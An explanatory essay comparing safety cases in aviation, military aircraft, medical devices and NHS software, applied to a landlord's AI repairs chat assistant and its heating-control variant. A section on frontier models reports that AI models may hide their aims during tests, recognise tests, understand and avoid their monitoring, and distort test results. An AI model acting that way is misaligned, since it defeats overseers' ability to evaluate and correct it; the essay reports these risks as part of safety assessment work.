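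Many of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew as it approaches the altitude they selected. Engineers break this requirement into detailed software requirements, write code for each, and test the code against them. They record the links between these in both directions, so a reviewer can find the test for any requirement and the requirement behind any piece of code, and can spot code that has no requirement. At levels A to C, the engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run, which is called structural coverage.

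The approval applies to a recorded configuration, meaning exact versions of the requirements, code and test results. Manufacturers can change this configuration if they control the change. At a minimum, the FAA expects them to assess how a modification affects the existing safety assessment. The outcome may be a short statement that the assessment still applies, or a plan for showing compliance again.

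DO-178C contains no explicit argument that software which meets its objectives is safe enough. Holloway and Graydon (2018) worked one out at NASA for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*, which is 191 pages long with its appendices. They observe that it is hard to see why the evidence supports the conclusions, and that the standard depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Software can therefore meet the standard and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong.

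The best-known example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The plane's software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, which its requirements allowed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Congress later told the FAA to require manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

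### The military Air System Safety Case

The Military Aviation Authority's safety case for an aircraft makes the top-level claim that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. The supporting argument covers the operating context, the hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case itself, and the organisation's safety management. Civil certification, by contrast, relies mainly on compliance.

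The authority's manual includes a worked argument about aircrew. A claim that all aircrew are qualified would be false at any unit that trains people, so the manual suggests claiming that everyone is either qualified or being taught by a qualified instructor. The supporting evidence includes logbooks and proof that the unit has enough flying hours for its crews to stay in practice. If the hours are cut, this part of the argument fails even though the aircraft have not changed.

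The case develops in four stages. Before the Ministry of Defence chooses an aircraft, the head of the programme must show that people could manage it safely throughout its life. The second stage sets the safety requirements and how the programme will prove that the aircraft meets them. The third stage is a live case for test flying, and the fourth is a live case for service. The person accountable for the risk to life in that flying owns each case. The authority reviews a report at every stage, and the owner of the service case produces a new report every year.

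The owner must also arrange independent assurance but can choose who provides it, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or rank do not put undue pressure on the reviewer. The authority is organisationally separate but not fully external, because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence, which also creates most of the risk.

If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own safety case. They can share evidence about the airframe, but a contractor that makes short test flights after maintenance needs a much narrower argument than a squadron that flies in combat.

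### European rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning, which does not fit easily into DO-178C. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems take some decisions or actions under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

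EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI for later. A language model like the one behind the repairs assistant would therefore fall outside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on a new issue of its technical guidance, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

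Individual products can still seek approval. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) describes a system from Daedalean that uses machine learning to spot other aircraft. By June 2025, the company had completed two of four audits for approval at level C, which covers failures with major but not hazardous effects. It expected certification by the end of that year, but neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced it. The system has one narrow task, so its makers can specify what it should do much more precisely than a landlord can for a chat assistant.

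### How makers of medical devices show safety

The main standard for managing the risks of a medical device is ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies hazards in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk and compares it with criteria it has set for itself. It then reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference: safer design, protective measures such as alarms, and warnings or training. It must also check whether its safeguards create new risks, and weigh the overall residual risk against the medical benefit. This work continues after the device goes on sale. ISO 14971 covers devices as different as thermometers and artificial hearts, so it is reasonable that it sets no acceptable probability of death.

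IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software and sorts the software into three classes. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B for less serious injury, and class A for software that poses no unacceptable risk. The classification takes into account safeguards outside the software, so a mechanical limit on how fast a pump can run may lower the class of the program that controls it. As in aviation, a higher class requires more detailed design and checking.

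The standard also covers bought-in components, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". For classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs a component to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults for anything dangerous. A database company can produce such a list, but a complete one is hard to imagine for a language model, which may answer a question correctly and then get a paraphrase of it wrong.

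Devices also need clinical evidence, which international guidance on medical software divides into three parts. For software that flags bleeding on brain scans, the manufacturer has to show that the features the software looks for are signs of bleeding, that it detects them reliably, and that its output achieves the intended purpose with real patients. Software could meet the first two requirements and fail the third, for example if radiologists already find nearly every bleed and the false alarms delay other patients. The association has no equivalent of the third requirement before release. It tests whether the right telephone number appears, but not whether a tenant calls it.

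An outside body then reviews the evidence for most devices that carry more than a low risk. In the US this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears many devices because they are as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. In Britain and the EU, organisations approved by the authorities do most of these assessments, and manufacturers can themselves declare that many low-risk devices comply.

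None of this normally requires a safety case, but the FDA made an exception for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including injuries and deaths, and there were 87 recalls. The FDA attributed many of the problems to poor design. On some pumps, for example, one press of a key could register as two, so a nurse who entered 5 might set a rate of 55.

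In 2010 the FDA proposed that infusion pump manufacturers organise their evidence as a safety assurance case, and it confirmed this in guidance in 2014. It asked for claims about the pump's safety, evidence for them and an argument connecting the two, covering hazards from software and electrical faults to contamination and user mistakes. The guidance is not binding, and the pump still has to be as safe and effective as one already on sale. The request suggests that the FDA, after decades of experience with standards and test reports, found them insufficient, at least for a device with this record.

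Software changes more often than most devices, and significant changes can require a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the change and what result the change must achieve. It can then release changes that stay within the plan. The association's table of changes and tests is similar, but no regulator has approved it.

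### One product and many safety cases

England has two standards for health software, including software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to each organisation that deploys the product. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered and suitably experienced clinician.

Suppose 30 hospitals buy the same AI note-taking software. The manufacturer writes one safety case under DCB0129, and each hospital writes its own under DCB0160. The manufacturer can test how often the software invents a diagnosis, but only the hospital knows which record system receives the notes, how much time its doctors have to check them and what happens when the network fails. An error rate that is tolerable in a quiet clinic may be dangerous in a crowded emergency department.

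The manufacturer's safety case will probably rely on a safeguard such as "a clinician checks every note before filing it". The manufacturer can provide a button for approving the note, but it cannot make the clinician read it. The hospital's safety case therefore has to give evidence that clinicians do check the notes. If no hospital provides that evidence, the manufacturer's argument has a gap, even if its own tests are excellent.

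The association's safety case resembles one of the 30 local ones, but it has no manufacturer's case to build on. The association therefore has to run tests that a hospital could expect the manufacturer to have done.

### The short case in comparison

| | Civil aircraft | British military aircraft | Medical devices | Health software in England | Short case for the repairs assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
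| Reviewer | The aviation regulator | The military regulator and an independent reviewer | A regulator or approved body, except for many low-risk devices | Clinical safety officers at the manufacturer and each deployer | Someone from another landlord, for half a day |
| Legal force | The law requires certification; the guidance is optional | Military regulations require the case | The law sets the requirements; standards are the usual way to meet them | National standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 | None of its own |
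| Numerical targets | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | No single figure; risks must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | Manufacturer's own criteria | Each organisation's own criteria | 0.85 missed emergencies a year, the association's own limit |
| Depth of evidence | Design analysis, component data and tests | Equipment, crews, training and maintenance | Design records, tests and clinical evidence | The product, plus its local use | 700 test messages, account settings and logs |
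| Independence | Increases with the severity of failure | The owner chooses a reviewer free from undue pressure | Outside assessment for higher-risk devices | Safety officers usually work for the organisation they assess | One outside reviewer |
| Traceability | Requirement to code to test | Claim to evidence | Hazard to safeguard to proof that it works | Hazard to safeguard to evidence | Claim to test file, with nothing inside the model |
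| Configuration control | Approval covers a recorded design | The case states the aircraft's configuration and role | The manufacturer controls each version | Product version and local settings | Version record and change log; the supplier controls the model |
| Handling of change | Impact assessment, sometimes a new approval | Review of the case and an annual report | Significant changes may need new approval | Manufacturer and deployers review their cases | New tests, a new argument or a new case |

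The last column differs from the others partly just because the association's case is shorter, with links to the full hazard log and all 700 test messages. An aircraft manufacturer's report to senior managers would leave out just as much detail.

Other things are missing that no link could supply. The association has no record of how engineers specified and checked the model, because the supplier hasn't given it one. Nobody outside the organisation set the limit of 0.85 or can refuse permission to launch. The director of housing can refuse, but she also answers for the budget that paid for the assistant.

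The association also learns only from its own tenants. Aviation authorities collect reports from every operator of an aircraft type, and they can order all of them to fix a fault that one has discovered. If another landlord's assistant, built on the same model, missed a carbon monoxide leak last week, the association would probably not hear about it. Even without a regulator, it could exchange incident logs with a few other landlords. Ten landlords of its size would together see about 1,700 emergencies a year, enough to reveal a fault that each alone might miss for months.

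### Methods that do not carry over to a learned model

Many aviation engineering methods work well on the parts around the model. The booking account, the filters and the telephone list are ordinary software, so the association can specify them, trace each requirement to a test and control every change. The model is different because nobody wrote down in full how it should behave. Its supplier trained it on a huge amount of text, and there is no written requirement for how it should answer a tenant who notices a funny smell by the cooker.

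Traceability therefore fails between the requirement and the test. The association can require the right emergency number and test for it, but no identifiable part of the model produces that number, as a few lines of code would. EASA notes that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements and cannot be separated from the data and training. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must therefore assess the data as well as the software.

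This substitute is reasonable for a system that spots aircraft, because its makers can list the aircraft, distances and weather that the training images must include. It helps a landlord very little, because the association cannot inspect the supplier's data and could not list everything a tenant might write.

Structural coverage loses nearly all its value for a language model. The program that runs the model performs much the same multiplications and additions for every message, so a single question about a tap may run almost all of the code. The engineers would then have excellent coverage but would not know how the model responds to messages about gas leaks.

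Redundancy calculations also fail if the backup is another copy of the model, because both copies are likely to misunderstand the same message, whereas two identical pumps seldom break in the same hour. Changes to a model are also harder to contain. When a programmer edits the altitude warning, the traceability records show which tests to repeat. Retraining can alter every number in the model, so the association has no sound basis for skipping any of its tests.

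For the model itself, that leaves statistical testing, limits on what it can do, and monitoring in use. Statistical testing cannot come close to aviation's targets, since 700 test messages without a miss show, at best, that the miss rate is below about 1 in 230. A learned model should therefore not be the only safeguard against catastrophe. The most useful rule for a small organisation to borrow from aviation is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

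The repairs assistant does not fully meet this rule. The FAA expects engineers to consider common causes, meaning single causes that can defeat several safeguards at once. A single odd phrase can get past both the filter and the model, and a call handler might then take up to an hour to notice. An aircraft manufacturer would have to add a safeguard that worked in time. The director of housing could accept the delay because no regulator had to agree.

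## When a short case is enough

An aircraft manufacturer needs far more pages than the housing association to justify its product, but there is little evidence that longer safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues report that industries adopted safety cases without conclusive evidence that they work, and there is even less evidence about how long a case should be. Most of the evidence on length comes from one military accident and a survey of NHS paperwork.

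### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes its last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of them for a fire in the bomb bay. Soon afterwards, a camera operator reported flames behind the right-hand engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

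The Nimrod caught fire because fuel leaked, not because anyone attacked it. The fuel escaped either during refuelling or from a coupling, and a pipe at about 400 degrees ignited it. The crew could not reach that part of the lower fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from the original design and from modifications from the 1960s onwards. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone, and people assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years.

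The Nimrod also had a safety case, which the original manufacturers took four years to write and charged several hundred thousand pounds for. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. About 40 per cent of the risks were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

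Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led a two-year review of the loss for the Defence Secretary. In his report of October 2009, he made 84 recommendations and accused the military of "paper safety". He found that safety cases were too long, repetitive and obscure, partly because length helped consultants justify their invoices and gave a report what he called a "thud factor". The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

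Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable if people used them properly. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged authors to assume safety. His six principles were that the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

### What the accident shows about length

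The Nimrod safety case was long and expensive, and it missed an obvious fire risk. A long document therefore doesn't prove that anyone searched thoroughly for hazards. But the accident doesn't show that a short case would have done better. Haddon-Cave studied a single safety case because it had failed, and he had no similar aircraft with a short one to compare it with.

Most of his criticisms could also apply to a short document. A consultant can write four pages about an aircraft without visiting it, and someone writing a single paragraph can still assume that the system is safe. Only two of the six principles, "succinct" and "document-lite", are directly about size. "Home-grown" was probably more important for the Nimrod, because the people who maintained it knew far more about its condition than someone working from old design documents. For the repairs assistant, this would mean having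 call handlers help write the safety case. The association can check whether the case is accessible by asking a handler on the night shift where to find it.

Short cases can also mislead by leaving the details of unresolved hazards to another document. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, about diagrams that claim all identified hazards have acceptable safeguards and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less clear-cut. A four-page report could easily make the same claim, and many readers would never open the log. One precaution is to state on the first page how many hazards the log contains, how many still exceed the limit and which of those is worst. In the Nimrod case, 40 per cent of the risks were still open, and whoever signed it off might have hesitated if that figure had been in the first line.

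The best support for a short case is an opinion rather than a measured result. Lord Cullen, the experienced judge who chaired the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, saw no need for a safety case to contain the detailed assessment of every risk. He thought it should be enough to identify the methods and tell readers where to find the details. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what happened in practice, so a link to the details is useful only if someone follows it and then checks the system itself.

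### Missing cases in the English NHS

Under the two standards for health software in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160, a digital product needs one safety case from its manufacturer and another from each organisation that uses it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many products had both. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of these reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments.

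Only 17.3 per cent of deployments (1,612 of 9,292) had both safety cases, and 70.1 per cent (5,982 of 8,536) had no documented assurance. These figures exclude many deployments because many organisations could count their products but could not say which had a safety case. The paper estimates that more than 10,000 deployments lack any assurance by assuming that the excluded ones are similar. The true number could be higher, because organisations that couldn't answer may well keep worse records, and some seem to have interpreted the standards narrowly. For example, three hospital trusts said they used only three products each.

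Full compliance is possible, at least on paper. Thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest of them used 50 products.

Oskrochi and colleagues counted the safety cases that organisations reported having. They did not assess the quality of those cases, and their figures do not measure harm. They acknowledge that some cases are lightly edited templates or copies from another organisation. The Nimrod had a safety case, so it would have counted as assured by this measure. Some of the safety cases counted as missing may also exist, since one organisation said that suppliers should provide them by default but that it kept no record of them.

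The study has no data on injuries either, so it cannot show whether patients are safer where more products have safety cases. According to the study, software faults can stay hidden for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have found the error.

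The same researchers then used the free-text replies and new staffing figures to look for the causes of low compliance. BMJ Group, which published the follow-up in August 2026, lists four: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective assurance processes, and a habit of adding the clinical safety officer's job to somebody's existing role. The average hospital trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers, and the replies suggested that even this figure overstated the time they had.

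In the first study, the average trust had 107 products. At 220 working days a year, 1.3 officers would have less than three days a year for each product, including new purchases, updates and incidents. That isn't enough time to write and maintain a long safety case, so many of these products will realistically have a short case or none. But neither study tested whether shorter cases would improve compliance, and lack of time is only part of the problem, because an organisation that doesn't know the standard applies to a product won't write even a short case for it.

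### Matching the requirements to the risk

NHS England is reviewing both standards. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other specialists. Every group wanted the requirements to remain mandatory. There was also wide support for tiers like those for medical devices, with stricter requirements for high-risk products and more flexibility for others. NHS England has since put the review to public consultation and plans to report on the responses and propose revisions to the standards.

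The review may also make the standards more binding. NHS England says that organisations must still only "have regard to" the current versions, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe compliance as a legal requirement. A change in the law in July 2025 replaced the duty to have regard with a duty to comply, and NHS England expects future versions to use the stronger power. Without tiers, more binding standards would mostly add to the work that safety officers already have no time for.

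The EU's AI Act also has stricter requirements for riskier systems, but it adjusts the paperwork partly by company size. Smaller companies that provide high-risk systems may simplify the required technical documentation, though they must still cover the same elements. This helps companies with few staff, but a company's size is a poor guide to how much argument a reader needs, because three people could build a system that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first.

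### Frontier models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much longer. More than 65 of its pages cover a single threat, "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which is roughly when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend while doing work where this could be disastrous. The argument has eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims.

The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. This claim has four sub-claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If such misalignment existed, the report claims only that safeguards would be "somewhat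 likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument as arithmetic. It splits the overall risk by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product of three terms. As with the association's filter and model, a low product is convincing only if the terms don't rise together. For example, a model that can hide its aims during tests might also be better at avoiding the monitoring meant to catch it later.

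Anthropic lists this kind of doubt among its limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. They may also recognise tests more often than anyone has detected, and some misalignment may appear only in situations testers haven't tried. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also accepts that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think.

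It would be hard to fit such an argument into a few pages. The association can count emergencies, about 170 a year, and compare the misses with a limit. Nobody can count catastrophes this way, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence and explain why each piece is relevant. The models also have far more ways to cause harm than a system with two booking operations. Developers also have to consider whether the model has distorted the test results. A four-page version could state the eight claims, but readers would have to take nearly all of them on trust.

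A long report has drawbacks too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most press coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web considered a disclosure in the fourth section more serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap, but a reader could easily miss it in an hour of reading. A long report, like a short one, needs to give the worst known problems on its first page.

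More pages don't guarantee a deeper review either. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. The association's reviewer had only half a day, but could open the test files and found that staff had written some of the messages.

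OpenAI is less sure that a full safety case is possible yet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

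Some of the most useful measures in OpenAI's training safety guidelines require very little documentation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, describes a "dissenting report" in which another employee looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The training team must reply, and senior reviewers then read the case. Any one of them can stop the training run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

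The housing association could produce its own dissenting report in an afternoon by asking somebody outside the project to write one page arguing against the launch. This would also help counter confirmation bias, which affects both short and long cases.

### A rule for choosing

The extra pages of a full case let readers check steps that a short case asks them to accept. Their value depends on what an undetected mistake in the case would cost:

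> expected cost = chance of a mistake in the case × harm done before somebody corrects it

Nobody could put reliable numbers into this formula, but it helps explain which features of a system matter. Severity is how badly one failure could hurt someone, and scale is how many people the same fault could affect. If the harm is hard to reverse, or nobody can step in while the system acts, more harm occurs before anyone can correct the mistake. Novelty makes a mistake more likely because the authors have little experience of how such systems fail. A legal duty applies regardless of the formula.

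These considerations lead to a rule:

1. If the law or a regulator requires a particular form, use it.
2. Write a full case if one failure could kill or permanently injure someone and no person or separate safeguard is likely to step in first.
3. Write a full case if a single fault could seriously harm many people before anyone could stop it.
4. Otherwise, write a short case, but give every hazard that could kill someone a complete argument of its own.
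5. If the system is too new for anyone to judge points 2 and 3, assume the worse answer or restrict its use until there is enough experience to judge.

No standard contains this rule, and "likely" is its weakest word because anyone who wants to avoid writing a full case can describe a safeguard as likely to work. The burden of proof therefore has to apply here as well, and authors should assume that nobody will step in unless they can show otherwise.

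The table applies the considerations to the repairs assistant and to a version that can also switch off tenants' heating remotely. The details of both are invented.

| Consideration | Repairs assistant | With control of the heating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Someone could die if it misses an emergency. | A frail tenant could also die in a cold home. |
| Reversibility | A call handler can telephone the tenant within an hour. | An engineer must visit before a boiler restarts. |
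| Autonomy | Tenants can ignore its advice, and staff can change its bookings. | It acts on the boiler directly. |
| Scale | Usually one household at a time. | Up to 3,000 homes at once. |
| Novelty | Little experience, but staff read every conversation. | No tests of how often it would switch off a boiler wrongly. |
| Legal duty | No law requires a safety case for it. | The landlord must keep the heating in working order. |

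### The repairs assistant under the rule

A short case is defensible here even though a death is possible, because the assistant does not cause the gas leak and is not the tenant's only protection. The emergency numbers are on the page, the telephone line is open whenever the chat is, and a call handler reads the conversation within an hour. But an hour is too long for some leaks, and a tenant who doesn't recognise the smell may not telephone. The assistant is therefore close to needing a full case, and a reasonable director could ask for one.

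A short case is defensible if it includes the complete argument about missed emergencies, with the test method, the arithmetic and the remaining doubts. That argument will probably be longer than the arguments about the other four hazards combined. This imbalance is sensible, and it avoids the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case, which gave every hazard similar attention.

The list of emergency telephone numbers is an exception to the entry for scale, because one wrong entry could affect every tenant who needs that number. With monthly checks, about 14 tenants could get a wrong number before anyone noticed. The daily automatic comparison from the aviation example would usually reduce that to one tenant at most, and setting it up would take less time than writing a full safety case. When a feature of the system seems to require a full case, the association could consider changing the feature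 instead.

### The same system with control of the heating

Letting the assistant switch off heating could save a life. If a tenant reports a headache and a boiler with a yellow flame, both possible signs of carbon monoxide, the assistant could switch off the boiler at once. But it could also misunderstand a message and switch off a working boiler in January.

Suppose 3,000 homes have boilers that accept remote commands, and the association has 20 engineers who can each make eight visits a day. If one fault switched off every boiler, the engineers would need almost 19 days to restart them. The system has no access to health records, so it could not tell which tenants were most at risk from the cold. Residents of sheltered housing cannot open the chat, but they could still lose their heating if another tenant's message switched off a communal boiler. Points 2 and 3 of the rule both require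 a full case.

The existing tests would be little help. All 700 messages describe emergencies, so they cannot measure how often the assistant would switch off a boiler when somebody asks about a dripping tap. If it made that mistake in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, about 40 households a year would lose their heating for no reason. To show the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the association would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations, or about nine months of use, without a wrongful shutdown, by the same 3/*n* rule. The association could collect this evidence safely by having the system record each command it would have sent, without sending it, while the call handlers mark the wrong ones.

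A full case would also have to trace the command from the chat page to the boiler, explain what happens if the connection fails halfway, cover attackers who send false commands, and show how the association finds and helps a household that has lost its heating. A colleague from another landlord could not review all this in half a day. The reviewers would need to include a heating engineer and a security specialist, and somebody outside the project should have the power to refuse.

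A simpler option is to let the assistant recommend a shutdown and leave the decision to a call handler. The handler telephones the tenant before sending the shutdown command, which the assistant's own account has no permission to send. The heating system also refuses any command to switch off a communal boiler and accepts no more than ten other shutdowns a day. At most ten households would therefore lose their heating in a day, and the engineers could visit all of them before the evening.

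This version would still need a new safety case, because the top claim doesn't cover it, but a short one could be enough. Its weakest point would be the call handler, who after a hundred sensible recommendations in a row might start pressing the button without telephoning. Before relying on handlers as a safeguard, the association should mix a few wrong recommendations in with the real ones, with the button disconnected for those homes, and count how many the handlers reject.
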